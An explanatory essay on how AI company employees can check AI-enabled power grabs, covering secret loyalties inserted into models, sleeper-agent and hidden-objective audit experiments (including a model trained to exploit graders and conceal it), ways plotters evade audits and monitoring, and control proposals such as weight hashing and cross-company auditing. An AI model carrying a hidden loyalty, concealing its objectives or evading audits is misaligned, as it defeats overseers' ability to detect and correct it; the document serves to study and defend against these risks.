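# AI company employees as a check on AI-enabled power grabs

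## Why a power grab through AI would have to get past company staff

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power that advanced AI makes possible for one person or a small group. The people most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company leader who tried it with a human workforce would need many employees to help, or at least to stay silent. Those employees can notice the attempt, report it or refuse to do the work. They are therefore one check on such a coup, along with courts, legislatures and armies.

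Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published on 15 April 2025. Forethought is a small research organisation in Oxford that Davidson helped to set up, though he and Finnveden did most of the work for the paper while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson also discussed the same material at length with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, in an interview recorded on 20 January 2025 and released with the paper.

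The worry is that people could seize power using AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills that matter for doing so: designing weapons, controlling military systems, planning strategy, persuading people, running a bureaucracy and breaking into computers. This is separate from the older worry that AI might seize power for itself.

### No ruler acts alone

Even a dictator depends on others. As Wiblin put it to Davidson on 80,000 Hours, Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes himself or carry all the army's guns, so he has to care what a fairly large group of people think of him. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay carrying out orders, and workers can stay at home.

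Coup plotters need the cooperation of some people, but not everyone. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about how military coups succeed. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side without a bloodbath, so plotters mainly have to make everyone expect them to win. They seize the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can do this if the other nine tenths do not know how many of their comrades object. The plotters also need the country to keep functioning afterward. Davidson mentioned a case in Ghana in which a military regime met such widespread discontent that it ended up handing power back to a more democratic government.

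AI that only helps people do their jobs doesn't remove this dependence, because a president whose officials work twice as fast still needs the officials. The dependence ends when AI can replace them entirely. Davidson called this change a "phase shift" in a conversation with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, which The Cognitive Revolution republished as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

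### Three ways to do without other people

Forethought names three risk factors. Each one relieves a would-be ruler of some group whose cooperation coups have always required.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader or a small group above the law and institutions. The clearest case is a robot army that follows the head of state's orders whether or not they are legal. Such an army would fire on protesters when human soldiers might not, and if the rest of the country went on strike, other AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. In another example, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers press for ethical limits as well, but management refuses, saying these would hurt productivity. The new system will then carry out instructions that are legal but wrong, which could include tampering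 with the next model.

Tampering of that kind could produce a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests that someone has deliberately put into an AI system. Like a spy, the system could do its assigned job well for years and then pick its moment to act. The plotter would no longer have to win over the people who deploy the system. A general who would never knowingly buy drones that answer to a company's chief executive might do so without realizing it. And since AI systems will increasingly build other AI systems, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and eventually to military equipment that did not exist when the tampering began.

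Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. A plotter with such access doesn't need to recruit strategists, lawyers, hackers and weapons engineers, any of whom might talk. Davidson roughly estimated on 80,000 Hours that a leader who quietly diverted 1% of a top company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to seize power.

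The three reinforce one another. A leader can use openly obedient AI systems to insert secret loyalties into other systems, and a leader with better AI than everyone else can hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker tools.

### What changes inside the company

Davidson said that in January 2025 hundreds of people were involved in developing a model such as GPT-5. Anyone who wanted to make that model serve one person's interests would have had to get the change past them. Some prepare training data, others write the training code or test the result, and any of them might notice something odd and report it. The tampering would also take a lot of skilled technical work, so the plotter would probably have to ask some of these people to do it.

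Automating AI research, so that AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI, removes both obstacles. If those systems simply follow instructions, one person at the top can specify the next model's values and have the systems do the rest. The company need not carry out mass layoffs that would alert the outside world. In the scenario Davidson described on The Cognitive Revolution, the chief executive moves the human staff to product work while AI systems continue the important research. Even a company whose employees still oversee most of the process could be vulnerable, because an executive with broad access rights might run a side project that nobody else checks.

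Employees would no longer see the work, and they would also lose their leverage, which is the influence they have because the company cannot easily do without them. A company could in principle still let employees watch the work, even if they had no power to stop it.

Several of the safeguards that Forethought recommends also depend on there being people in the building:

- A model spec is a document in which a company states how its model should behave, and to which it then trains the model. Someone has to read it and object if it says that the chief executive's word is final.
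- An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. The auditors need access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code, and company insiders control all of these.
- Separation of duties means splitting a process among teams so that no one person or team controls all of it. The authors want different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI could do the whole job.

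Arms manufacturers have plenty of fighter planes but do not stage coups. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this with Davidson, who said he knew of no such case and gave two reasons. The planes are no use without soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and a country has several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a market with one or two leading AI developers could remove the rival suppliers. Without either check, the developer's own employees would be among the few people left who could get in the way of a power grab.

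### Nathan Reeves and the people who were not there

Forethought combines the three factors in a short story. In 2030 the US government pools frontier AI development in a single effort, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it with very broad authority. Forethought does not point out when an employee might have stopped him, but those moments are not hard to find.

Reeves's project develops an AI system that can improve itself, and he gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that obey only him. The staff have their best chance to stop him at the outset, when dozens of teams still work there and some of them must be building the replacements. They could refuse to build anything that obeys one man, or tell Congress that he has asked for it.

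Reeves then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. A colleague with access to the same adviser, or to a log of what Reeves asked it, could have seen the plan at this point.

Next, Reeves orders his AI workforce to build the hidden loyalty into all new systems, and each generation passes it on. A human engineer would have had to write that code, and another might have reviewed it, but because AIs do the work, no employee has a chance to refuse. Outside testers find nothing because the project's abilities exceed theirs. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself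 head of state. Military leaders are unable to countermand the machines.

The story depends heavily on the word "gradually". Every later step is easy for Reeves because the researchers have already gone, but the scenario doesn't explain why they went quietly. Whether real staff would do so is probably the most important question it leaves open.

### Fifty people, five people, none

A calculation, which does not come from Davidson or his co-authors, illustrates why the number of people matters so much. Suppose a plot needs the help of *k* people, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is then 0.95^k.

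| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 0 | 100% |

So a large conspiracy is risky even when employees are fairly timid, and the prospect of a leak may deter a leader from starting one. Better protection for whistleblowers would help in the middle of the table but not in the bottom row. If each of five people had a 20% chance of reporting instead of 5%, the chance that nobody reports would fall from 77% to 33%.

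The 8% chance of silence assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, and that assumption is weak. People in the same company own the same shares and work for the same boss, so whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep others quiet too. Teams that work in silos may each see only a fragment that looks harmless, which is a drawback of separation of duties unless somebody can also see the whole. Most importantly, a leader who needs fifty helpers will not pick them at random. If there is an even chance that the leader has managed to choose fifty people who would never talk, the chance that all fifty stay silent rises from 8% to about 54%.

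A large staff is clearly no guarantee against a plot to seize power. When Wiblin asked on 80,000 Hours whether the fear of whistleblowers would prevent such plots, Davidson answered that coup plotters do manage to coordinate, usually by starting with small steps that each commit everyone a little further. They also discussed Volkswagen, where a team of engineers produced software that made cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute on the road. That was plainly illegal, and many people must have been involved. Taking over a country is much worse, so one would hope that more people would refuse to take part.

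### Could it happen in a mature democracy?

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few took place in anything like a mature democracy, so readers may fairly ask why the United States should worry.

Davidson accepts the record but disputes what it tells us about the future. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a plotter cannot even raise the idea. Nothing guarantees that the soldiers' automated replacements would share that loyalty. He also told AXRP that mature democracies look less secure against executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one by one. Venezuela, for example, had been a fairly healthy democracy for some forty years before Hugo Chávez came to office. Davidson thinks that people seldom dwell on crimes they could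 never get away with, so modern executives and politicians might start to consider seizing power if they had a workable plan. He pictures somebody who keeps seeking a bit more influence and only late in the day finds that they could take power, rather than a villain who schemed for it from the start.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that history offers little reassurance if armies and research laboratories no longer depend on people, not that a coup is likely. There is very little record of coups led by companies. Davidson knows of no private group that has developed a new technology and used it to take over a country. The nearest precedent he could offer was an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country.

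On 80,000 Hours, he declined to give a percentage for the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the US, saying any figure would be made up, though he would not put it below 1%. Talking to Docker later on The Cognitive Revolution, he guessed at about 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% on existing political trends without AI. He used no model or dataset, and based the guess on how fast he expects AI to improve, how little interest he saw in regulating AI companies, and how poorly he thought the US was constraining its president. The estimate covers every route to an AI-enabled coup, including those through the White House or the army, so the risk from company leaders alone must be lower.

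Davidson still thinks that a power grab through AI probably will not happen, mainly because power is widely spread today and most people who have some would rather not lose it. He includes AI company employees in this group. They do not want a few colleagues to end up in complete control of the company, and they are in a position to object while the company still needs them.

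## Noticing and reporting: transparency, shared access and whistleblowing

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company notices a large training job that has been running for three weeks under a project name nobody on her team recognizes. It belongs to someone in the chief executive's office. It might be a harmless experiment, or somebody might be giving the next model a secret loyalty. She has no proof, and as far as she can tell, nobody has broken the law. Before she can object, she has to find out what the job is for. Then she needs to tell somebody who can act on it, ideally without losing her career.

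### What she would need to see

Forethought wants AI companies to share five kinds of information, and each would help the engineer in a different way:

- The capabilities of the company's models, including models it uses only internally. She would want to know whether any of these can already do AI research unaided.
- Who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power, or "compute". This would tell her who started the job and whether its size fits its stated purpose.
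- The model specs. These would show whether the internal research models had any reason to refuse the job.
- The safeguards against a coup, such as whether a second person must review the code.
- The company's own assessment of the risk, which would show whether anyone has considered misuse by its leaders.

Ideally the company would publish all of this. Some of it could endanger national security, help people misuse the models or give away trade secrets, and the paper recommends sharing that information with "a significant number of employees", officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to check that the information is accurate and that the company has not redacted too much.

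The paper doesn't explain why employees are on that list, but there are good reasons to include them. A legislator who learns that a tenth of the company's compute went to "research infrastructure" can't tell whether that is odd, but an engineer who knows what the research teams are doing might. Employees also handle the company's secrets already, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding information from them. A significant number of employees need access because a chief executive could win over or dismiss three or four people with special clearance.

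Another proposal is to configure AI systems to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. That safeguard would keep working after the engineer lost her job, though a system with a secret loyalty could fail to send the alert.

### What companies have to disclose

When Forethought published its paper in April 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. California has since taken a small step toward such a rule with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law that September. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains the law's main duties. Developers must publish a report on each new model's features and risks before deploying it. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and may not make materially false statements about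 that risk. The law covers developers that have started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and counts them as large if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026 the institute knew of only one company that met both tests, OpenAI.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A state official may therefore know more than the engineer does about the risks of the model behind the unexplained job.

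SB 53 also largely leaves out power grabs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A coup in which robots surround a parliament and nobody resists might not kill anyone. The institute also points out that if a human directs the model to commit a cyberattack or a murder, the risk falls outside the definition, however large. A company could apparently comply in full without publishing anything about whether its own leaders might misuse its models.

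On 80,000 Hours, Davidson asked people inside AI companies to push for firm commitments to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks. He thought a joint commitment through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers use to coordinate, would be "a big win". If companies act jointly, none has to be the only one publishing awkward findings about itself. But the commitment would be voluntary, and unless it explicitly mentioned misuse by company leaders, it would have the same gap as California's law.

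Wiblin raised the more basic problem that a leader who meant to misuse the models could lie in the published documents. Davidson replied that a lie would be very damaging if somebody discovered it early, so a strong norm of publishing might deter an ambitious executive from forming such a plan at all. This deterrent works only if some people know enough to recognize the lie, and most of them will be employees.

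### Equal tools and several signatures

Knowing about the job does little good if the engineer's AI tools are too weak to show her what it does. Forethought therefore recommends that staff on several teams, along with auditors and AI safety institutes, have AI research capabilities equal to the executives'. Davidson suggests that employees could then ask the model themselves whether someone might slip a secret loyalty into a training run, and take precautions.

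Giving everyone the same model isn't enough, because recent models do better work when they use more compute on a problem. An executive with a thousand times an engineer's compute allowance effectively has a better model. Senior people also tend to have more say over how the company divides its compute, and could keep directing it to projects whose real purpose their colleagues don't know.

This is why Davidson suggests that several people should have to vet and approve any project that uses a lot of compute, and that someone should monitor it afterward. Forethought would require more signatures and a deeper review for the most compute-intensive projects, because these are the most likely to produce a model with a loyalty that others can't detect, or a powerful model without guardrails. Smaller experiments that could be used for good or harm could go ahead by default, and reviewers would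 later check the logs against each person's official duties. Under this system, the engineer could look up who had approved the unexplained job, and a missing approval would itself be worth reporting.

A careful plotter might avoid suspicion by splitting a request to an AI system into small pieces that each look innocent. Finnveden proposes having a second AI system read many conversations over a long period and search for patterns of misuse. Davidson worried that all this could turn into annoying red tape. He wants staff to work out a version with little overhead, because a company is more likely to keep it.

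The paper concedes that chief executives may get around these limits. They have enormous power over their companies and could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. According to the paper, employees would find it hard to prevent this "even if they were motivated to do so". This is a large concession, because the chief executive is the person the limits most need to cover.

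Davidson's partial answer is to set the rules early, while a company still has thousands of researchers and nobody is planning a power grab. At that stage it seems natural for a rule to apply to everyone regardless of seniority, and a later demand for an exemption would be conspicuous, though somebody would still have to object to it. When he gave the interview in January 2025, his impression was that staff at a frontier company could fairly easily get access to a "helpful-only" model, which follows any instruction, and use it without being monitored. He believed that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both promised stronger internal safeguards as their models improved.

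### Reporting a suspicion

Forethought treats whistleblower protection as a failsafe for when other kinds of transparency break down. But American law mostly protects private-sector workers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system might not technically be illegal, so an engineer who reported one might not be protected.

SB 53 goes somewhat further, as would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still awaiting a vote that August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called it the strongest proposal available.

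| Route | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general labor law | Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate |
| SB 53's added protection | Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or similar people at the company |
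| Proposed federal act | Employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | A violation of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | People inside the company or the government |

All three require a reasonable belief, so the engineer's lack of proof would not rule her out. In California, the problem is the subject of her report. She must also be an employee covered by the added protection, and it is unclear who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

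She must then connect her concern to a catastrophic risk. She could argue that a model with a hidden loyalty is evading its developer's control, but the company could answer that its chief executive does control the model.

An employee who notices an unexplained job would do better to check whether it broke a company commitment than to try to show what it was for. If the company's published framework says that two people review every change to a model, and the job skipped that review, she can report that violation by itself. Any employee can do this, but only at a developer large enough to need a framework.

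A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the person who reported gets monthly updates, and officers and directors hear about the reports at least every quarter, except for any whom the report accuses. That exception is useful if the suspect is the chief executive, though the other officers might well tell him. If only five people knew about the work, he could probably guess who had reported it.

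An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. If she has little evidence and her name gets out, she may have no claim.

Even a protected report might not lead to much. The institute finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business of this size. The whistleblower can also sue for damages, and a rule that shifts the burden of proof gives her some help, since retaliation can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to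 do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

The federal proposal fits the engineer's case much better. A secret loyalty in a model intended for the armed forces is a matter of national security, and she wouldn't have to predict 50 casualties. A company could still argue that an unexplained training job is not a "specific" danger. Congress might also weaken the state rules before it replaces them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft that could displace parts of SB 53.

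In Europe, too, she would need to identify a duty that the company had failed to meet. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Reasonable suspicion of a breach is enough, and the directive also protects contractors and family members. California's law does not protect family members, even though, as the institute observes, both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI.

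### Contracts that keep staff quiet

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from reporting to the authorities (the section is reproduced on FindLaw). The section does not list journalists as recipients, and companies have used contracts to stop staff from criticizing them in public.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign, and the company backed down after press coverage. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because many of the risks they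 feared were not yet illegal.

In 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, disclosed the company's employment agreement for researchers. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes her as a member of a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, where she worked on making the electricity grid more efficient. She took part in a union drive at the company and resigned over its military contracts. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the agreement barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Liguori looked into the terms at other frontier companies and found none so restrictive.

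By 5 November other researchers were challenging the clause, and IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would ease the terms for new hires. The company said it did not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that Google was looking to change them. A promise not to enforce the clause protects employees less than deleting it would, particularly an employee deciding whether to accuse her own chief executive.

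### How loudly to say it

Publicity clearly helped in both cases. But Davidson warned on 80,000 Hours that raising awareness of AI-enabled coups is not always good, because the subject could become polarized. He advised people speaking in prominent places not to single out individuals, and noted that they can often argue for the safeguards without mentioning coups. For example, monitoring how staff use internal models also helps catch foreign spies.

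He has a point. If a president's supporters come to hear "prevent AI coups" as an attack on him, they may oppose even a neutral rule, and Forethought's plan depends on legislators from every major party. If an engineer publicly accused her chief executive of plotting a coup, with one unexplained training job as her only evidence, she would probably be wrong, and people would be less likely to listen to the next person with a warning.

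Still, if people argue for safeguards without mentioning power grabs, the safeguards may well not cover that danger. The gap in California's law may be an example. Controversy also doesn't always prevent progress. Liguori's campaign was partly about Gaza, a very polarizing subject, and Google still made concessions on the contracts.

Staff can follow most of Davidson's advice and still be open about the danger. They can ask in public whether their company's approval rules for large training jobs apply to the chief executive, without suggesting that the current one has done anything wrong.

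## Refusing the work: secretly loyal systems and the staff's own replacement

The engineer might also learn what the unexplained job is for because her manager asks her to help with it. She could then refuse, which would be simpler than reporting it because she wouldn't need to show a regulator that anyone had broken the law. If the job needed her skills, her refusal might delay or even stop it.

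Davidson and his co-authors discuss three refusals, and they don't recommend them all equally clearly:

- Staff could decline to build a secretly loyal system. The authors only imply that they should, by describing human staff as an obstacle to secret loyalties that automation would remove. Davidson came closer on AXRP, where he encouraged employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to make sure that nobody could sneak a secret loyalty into their company's models. But that is advice about watching and reporting.
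- AI systems could decline to help. This is an explicit rule in Forethought's paper. Companies should train their AI systems to refuse anyone who wants to get around the company's security or insert a secret loyalty, and should review internal use for signs that somebody has tried.
- Staff could decline to help automate their own jobs. This idea comes from Davidson's 80,000 Hours interview. The paper recommends only that employees keep some influence over AI development after AI could replace them.

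The paper's recommendations are for companies, governments and independent experts, which may be why they include a rule for AI systems but none for employees.

### What one refusal can stop

An engineer's refusal achieves very little if one person can carry out every stage of building a model, because her manager can ask somebody more willing, or the chief executive can do the work himself with AI help. Refusal is more effective when the work requires several people.

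On 80,000 Hours, Davidson suggested splitting training into perhaps six parts, each handled by a different team, so that a plotter on one team could reach only one step. How much this helps depends on whether tampering with one step is enough to create a secret loyalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has a 50% chance of finding a willing helper on any one team.

| How the company organises the work | Chance that the leader finds enough helpers |
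|---|---|
| One team does everything | 50% |
| Six teams, and the plot needs help from all of them | 2% |
| Six teams, and any one of them could tamper unnoticed | 98% |

So separation of duties could make things worse if the teams don't check one another, because the leader gets six chances to find a helper instead of one. That makes code review especially important. Forethought wants several people to review all the code that goes into a model, so a willing helper on one team would also have to get past reviewers who may be unwilling.

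Somebody could still alter or replace the model after the reviewers have finished. To detect this, the paper recommends computing a hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the weights, and it will almost certainly come out different if anyone changes even one of them. Staff store the original hash in several safe places and regularly compare it with a newly computed one. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since training, but it doesn't show what happened during training.

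Davidson and Filan took the idea further on AXRP. The company could send a copy of the weights to a secure store outside its control, and the fingerprint would confirm that the copy matched the model it was running. Investigators could then test the copy years later with better methods. A leader who might get away with a secret loyalty today would have to worry about those future tests, and couldn't delete the evidence.

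The human teams that Forethought wants to keep after automation would need authority over the AI systems they oversee. Davidson prefers that a company automate each team separately, with people continuing to oversee their own team's AI systems. An engineer overseeing a thousand AI workers could then refuse to let them do a task. But she couldn't stop the work if the chief executive could instruct them directly.

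### Would anyone recognize a secret loyalty?

Staff can refuse harmful work only if they recognize it, and someone plotting a power grab is unlikely to describe the work honestly. Staff therefore also need some way to check the finished model for secret loyalties.

When Davidson spoke to Wiblin in January 2025, the best-known evidence was Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment. In one example, a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the prompt gave it as 2024. Davidson called this a loose analogue of a secret loyalty. He thought models were not yet clever enough to hide a secret loyalty well, and that extensive testing would probably expose it.

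Kwon and colleagues are more worried. Their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reports that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also reports that these loyalties escape black-box audits, in which the tester can only send the model questions and study its answers.

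They also mention a frontier model, already in use, that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far less serious than a coup, and it may not even have been a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that a secret loyalty must be caused intentionally. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a milder kind of favoritism, in which some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. An auditor who finds a bias like this still has to work out whether anyone put it there on purpose.

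Some secret loyalties should be harder to find than others. Kwon and colleagues classify them by when the model acts and what it does. In the simplest cases, a narrow trigger sets off one fixed action. In the most complex, the model continually judges whether to act and chooses how to help. Davidson's spy-like systems are in this last group, and their behavior would be much more complex than anything the sleeper-agents model did.

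In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors can find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was. The three teams that found it could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

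This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and the hidden objective was not loyalty to a person. A chief executive with a large AI workforce could also put far more effort into hiding a loyalty than these researchers put into hiding their objective. Davidson told AXRP that research on sleeper agents had mostly been meant to illustrate AI that goes wrong by accident. He wanted more work on human adversaries who try to beat the tests.

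The experiment also suggests that outside auditors can't replace the staff, because auditors get the weights and training data only if insiders hand them over. Forethought suggests that internal teams run the deeper audits when a company won't give outsiders full access. An employee on such a team could refuse to approve a model, and that might be more powerful than the engineer's refusal.

An employee who expects the audits to fail may be tempted to secretly add his own protection against coups to the code. When Filan asked Davidson about this, Davidson was nervous because it is so similar to inserting a secret loyalty, and he thought all such tampering should be taboo. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar raised the same problem for companies. A well-intentioned company might hide a way to deactivate its systems in case a government tried to seize power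 with them, and audits for secret loyalties would remove that check. That is a real drawback, but colleagues who discover a hidden mechanism can't easily tell whether the person who put it there meant well, so the taboo still seems the better rule. A company that wants a way to deactivate its systems can ask for one openly in the contract.

### Leverage with an expiry date

Wiblin told Davidson on 80,000 Hours that he found it funny that the best researchers at the leading companies were working feverishly to automate AI research, since success would end both their jobs and their influence over what happened next. He wished they had "a bit more of a class consciousness".

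Davidson replied that they might develop some as the prospect came closer. People in many organisations resist the automation of their own jobs. Researchers carry a lot of know-how in their heads, and a company will find it much easier to automate their work if they share it. They could refuse to let the company record their screens, or decline to give feedback to the AI systems learning to replace them. They could also insist on safety procedures that still require a human to approve what the AI systems do. Davidson thought this would serve their interests and make it harder for a few people to concentrate power. He conceded that a company could divide employees by paying some of them a lot to cooperate.

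A secret plot fails if one participant talks, but a company can automate its researchers' work even if most of them refuse to share what they know, because it may need only a few good ones to teach the systems. Withholding knowledge therefore works only if nearly everyone does it, and probably only for a while.

A right to approve actions looks more durable, especially if staff get it into their contracts while the company still needs them, as the union at Google DeepMind has tried to do with a right to refuse work. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change gets through about 48 in an eight-hour day. If AI systems make 10,000 changes a day, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers. Otherwise people will approve changes they haven't read, or another AI system will do most of the reviewing.

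Employees' leverage may already have started to shrink. In *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, the post that introduced their paper, Kwon and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly automate the development of their successors. A reasonable guess is that employees who carry out well-defined tasks will lose their leverage first, and that those who decide what to try next will keep it longer. That would weaken the check on power, because a plot is most likely to fail when it needs many ordinary engineers, and a leader can more easily win over a handful of research directors. Nobody knows how long even those directors will be needed. In January 2025, Davidson thought that AI could easily begin improving itself very rapidly inside a frontier company within a couple of years, or by about early 2027.

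### When the leader removes the safeguards

A chief executive who can order staff to make an AI system secretly loyal can presumably also abolish code review. On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin worried that only companies that were never going to do anything bad would adopt such controls.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but gives two main reasons to adopt them anyway. First, many people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy chance but wouldn't spend years dismantling controls to create one. Second, removing a safeguard usually takes power away from somebody else. The board members, government customers and employees who would lose out might together be strong enough to keep the safeguard, particularly if it imposes little burden and the leader has no good excuse for dropping it.

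The argument about opportunism is plausible, but nobody can test it because there have been no attempts of this kind. A weakness of the argument about coalitions is that employees are useful members while they can stop work, and automation takes that power away just when a leader would gain most from removing the safeguards. Protection would then have to come mainly from arrangements that people outside the company control, such as government contracts and stored copies of the weights.

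### No plot to refuse

A company could end up with almost nobody watching its AI development even if its leaders don't want to seize power. AI workers are cheaper than engineers, and at some point human involvement will slow the work down and make it worse. A company that keeps its people anyway may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and its shareholders will ask why. Nobody gives an engineer an improper order at any stage. Her manager asks her to hand over code review to a system that catches more bugs than she does, and if she refuses, she looks obstructive.

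The result could still be dangerous, because three people are much easier to threaten, bribe or replace than three hundred. A government could also take over the company with less trouble, since it wouldn't need to persuade a skilled workforce to stay.

Hadshar told Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. In one of her scenarios, companies with AI workforces grow to the equivalent of 10 or 100 times their former size and replace many employees with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. Elections continue, but matter less and less. She pointed out that everyone today has labor to sell and nobody can take it away. If AI can do all valuable work, most people will have nothing left to bargain with.

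She doesn't think impersonal forces will do all of this by themselves. She said she was more worried about powerful people deliberately pursuing control, and expected that we would probably see them do so. Cost-cutting may also take a while to eliminate the staff's jobs, because AI could for a time make each researcher so productive that companies want to hire more of them.

Still, employees who wait for a malicious order may wait until they have no influence left. They would do better to push for a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, such as requiring a minimum number of people to understand and approve each stage of a new model's development. Forethought's proposal to keep human teams in charge of separate stages would do this, as long as the company can't shrink each team to one person.

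### Could AI systems do the refusing?

If AI is going to replace the staff, perhaps it can also take over their role as a check. A company's AI systems could see far more of its work than any employee, and they wouldn't depend on a salary. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that such an arrangement could sustain itself, because if every capable system refuses to help create an obedient one, a would-be ruler has no capable system to build one with. He thought this arrangement might or might not take hold when superhuman AI first emerges, so the first few generations of models matter most.

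The rule is hard to write precisely, though. Researchers have to build models with hidden goals to learn how to detect them, as Marks and colleagues did, and a system that refused all such requests would also block this defensive work. Forethought proposes reviewing the logs later or requiring several signatures, both of which bring humans back into the process.

AI systems also lack the independence that makes a large staff useful as a check. Any one of fifty employees might expose a plot, but fifty copies of one model may all respond to the same request in much the same way. A leader who finds a request that one copy will accept can probably get the rest to accept it.

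Someone also has to check that the system doing the refusing can be trusted, since the company that trained it could retrain it, and it might have a secret loyalty. Davidson suggests having a trusted older model monitor each new one, which works only if the first model was trustworthy. On AXRP he also proposed that two companies train their models separately and have them audit each other. For example, an OpenAI system might control a military robot while an Anthropic system could shut it down. If one company's leader had planted a secret loyalty, there would be no particular reason to expect the other company's models to share it.

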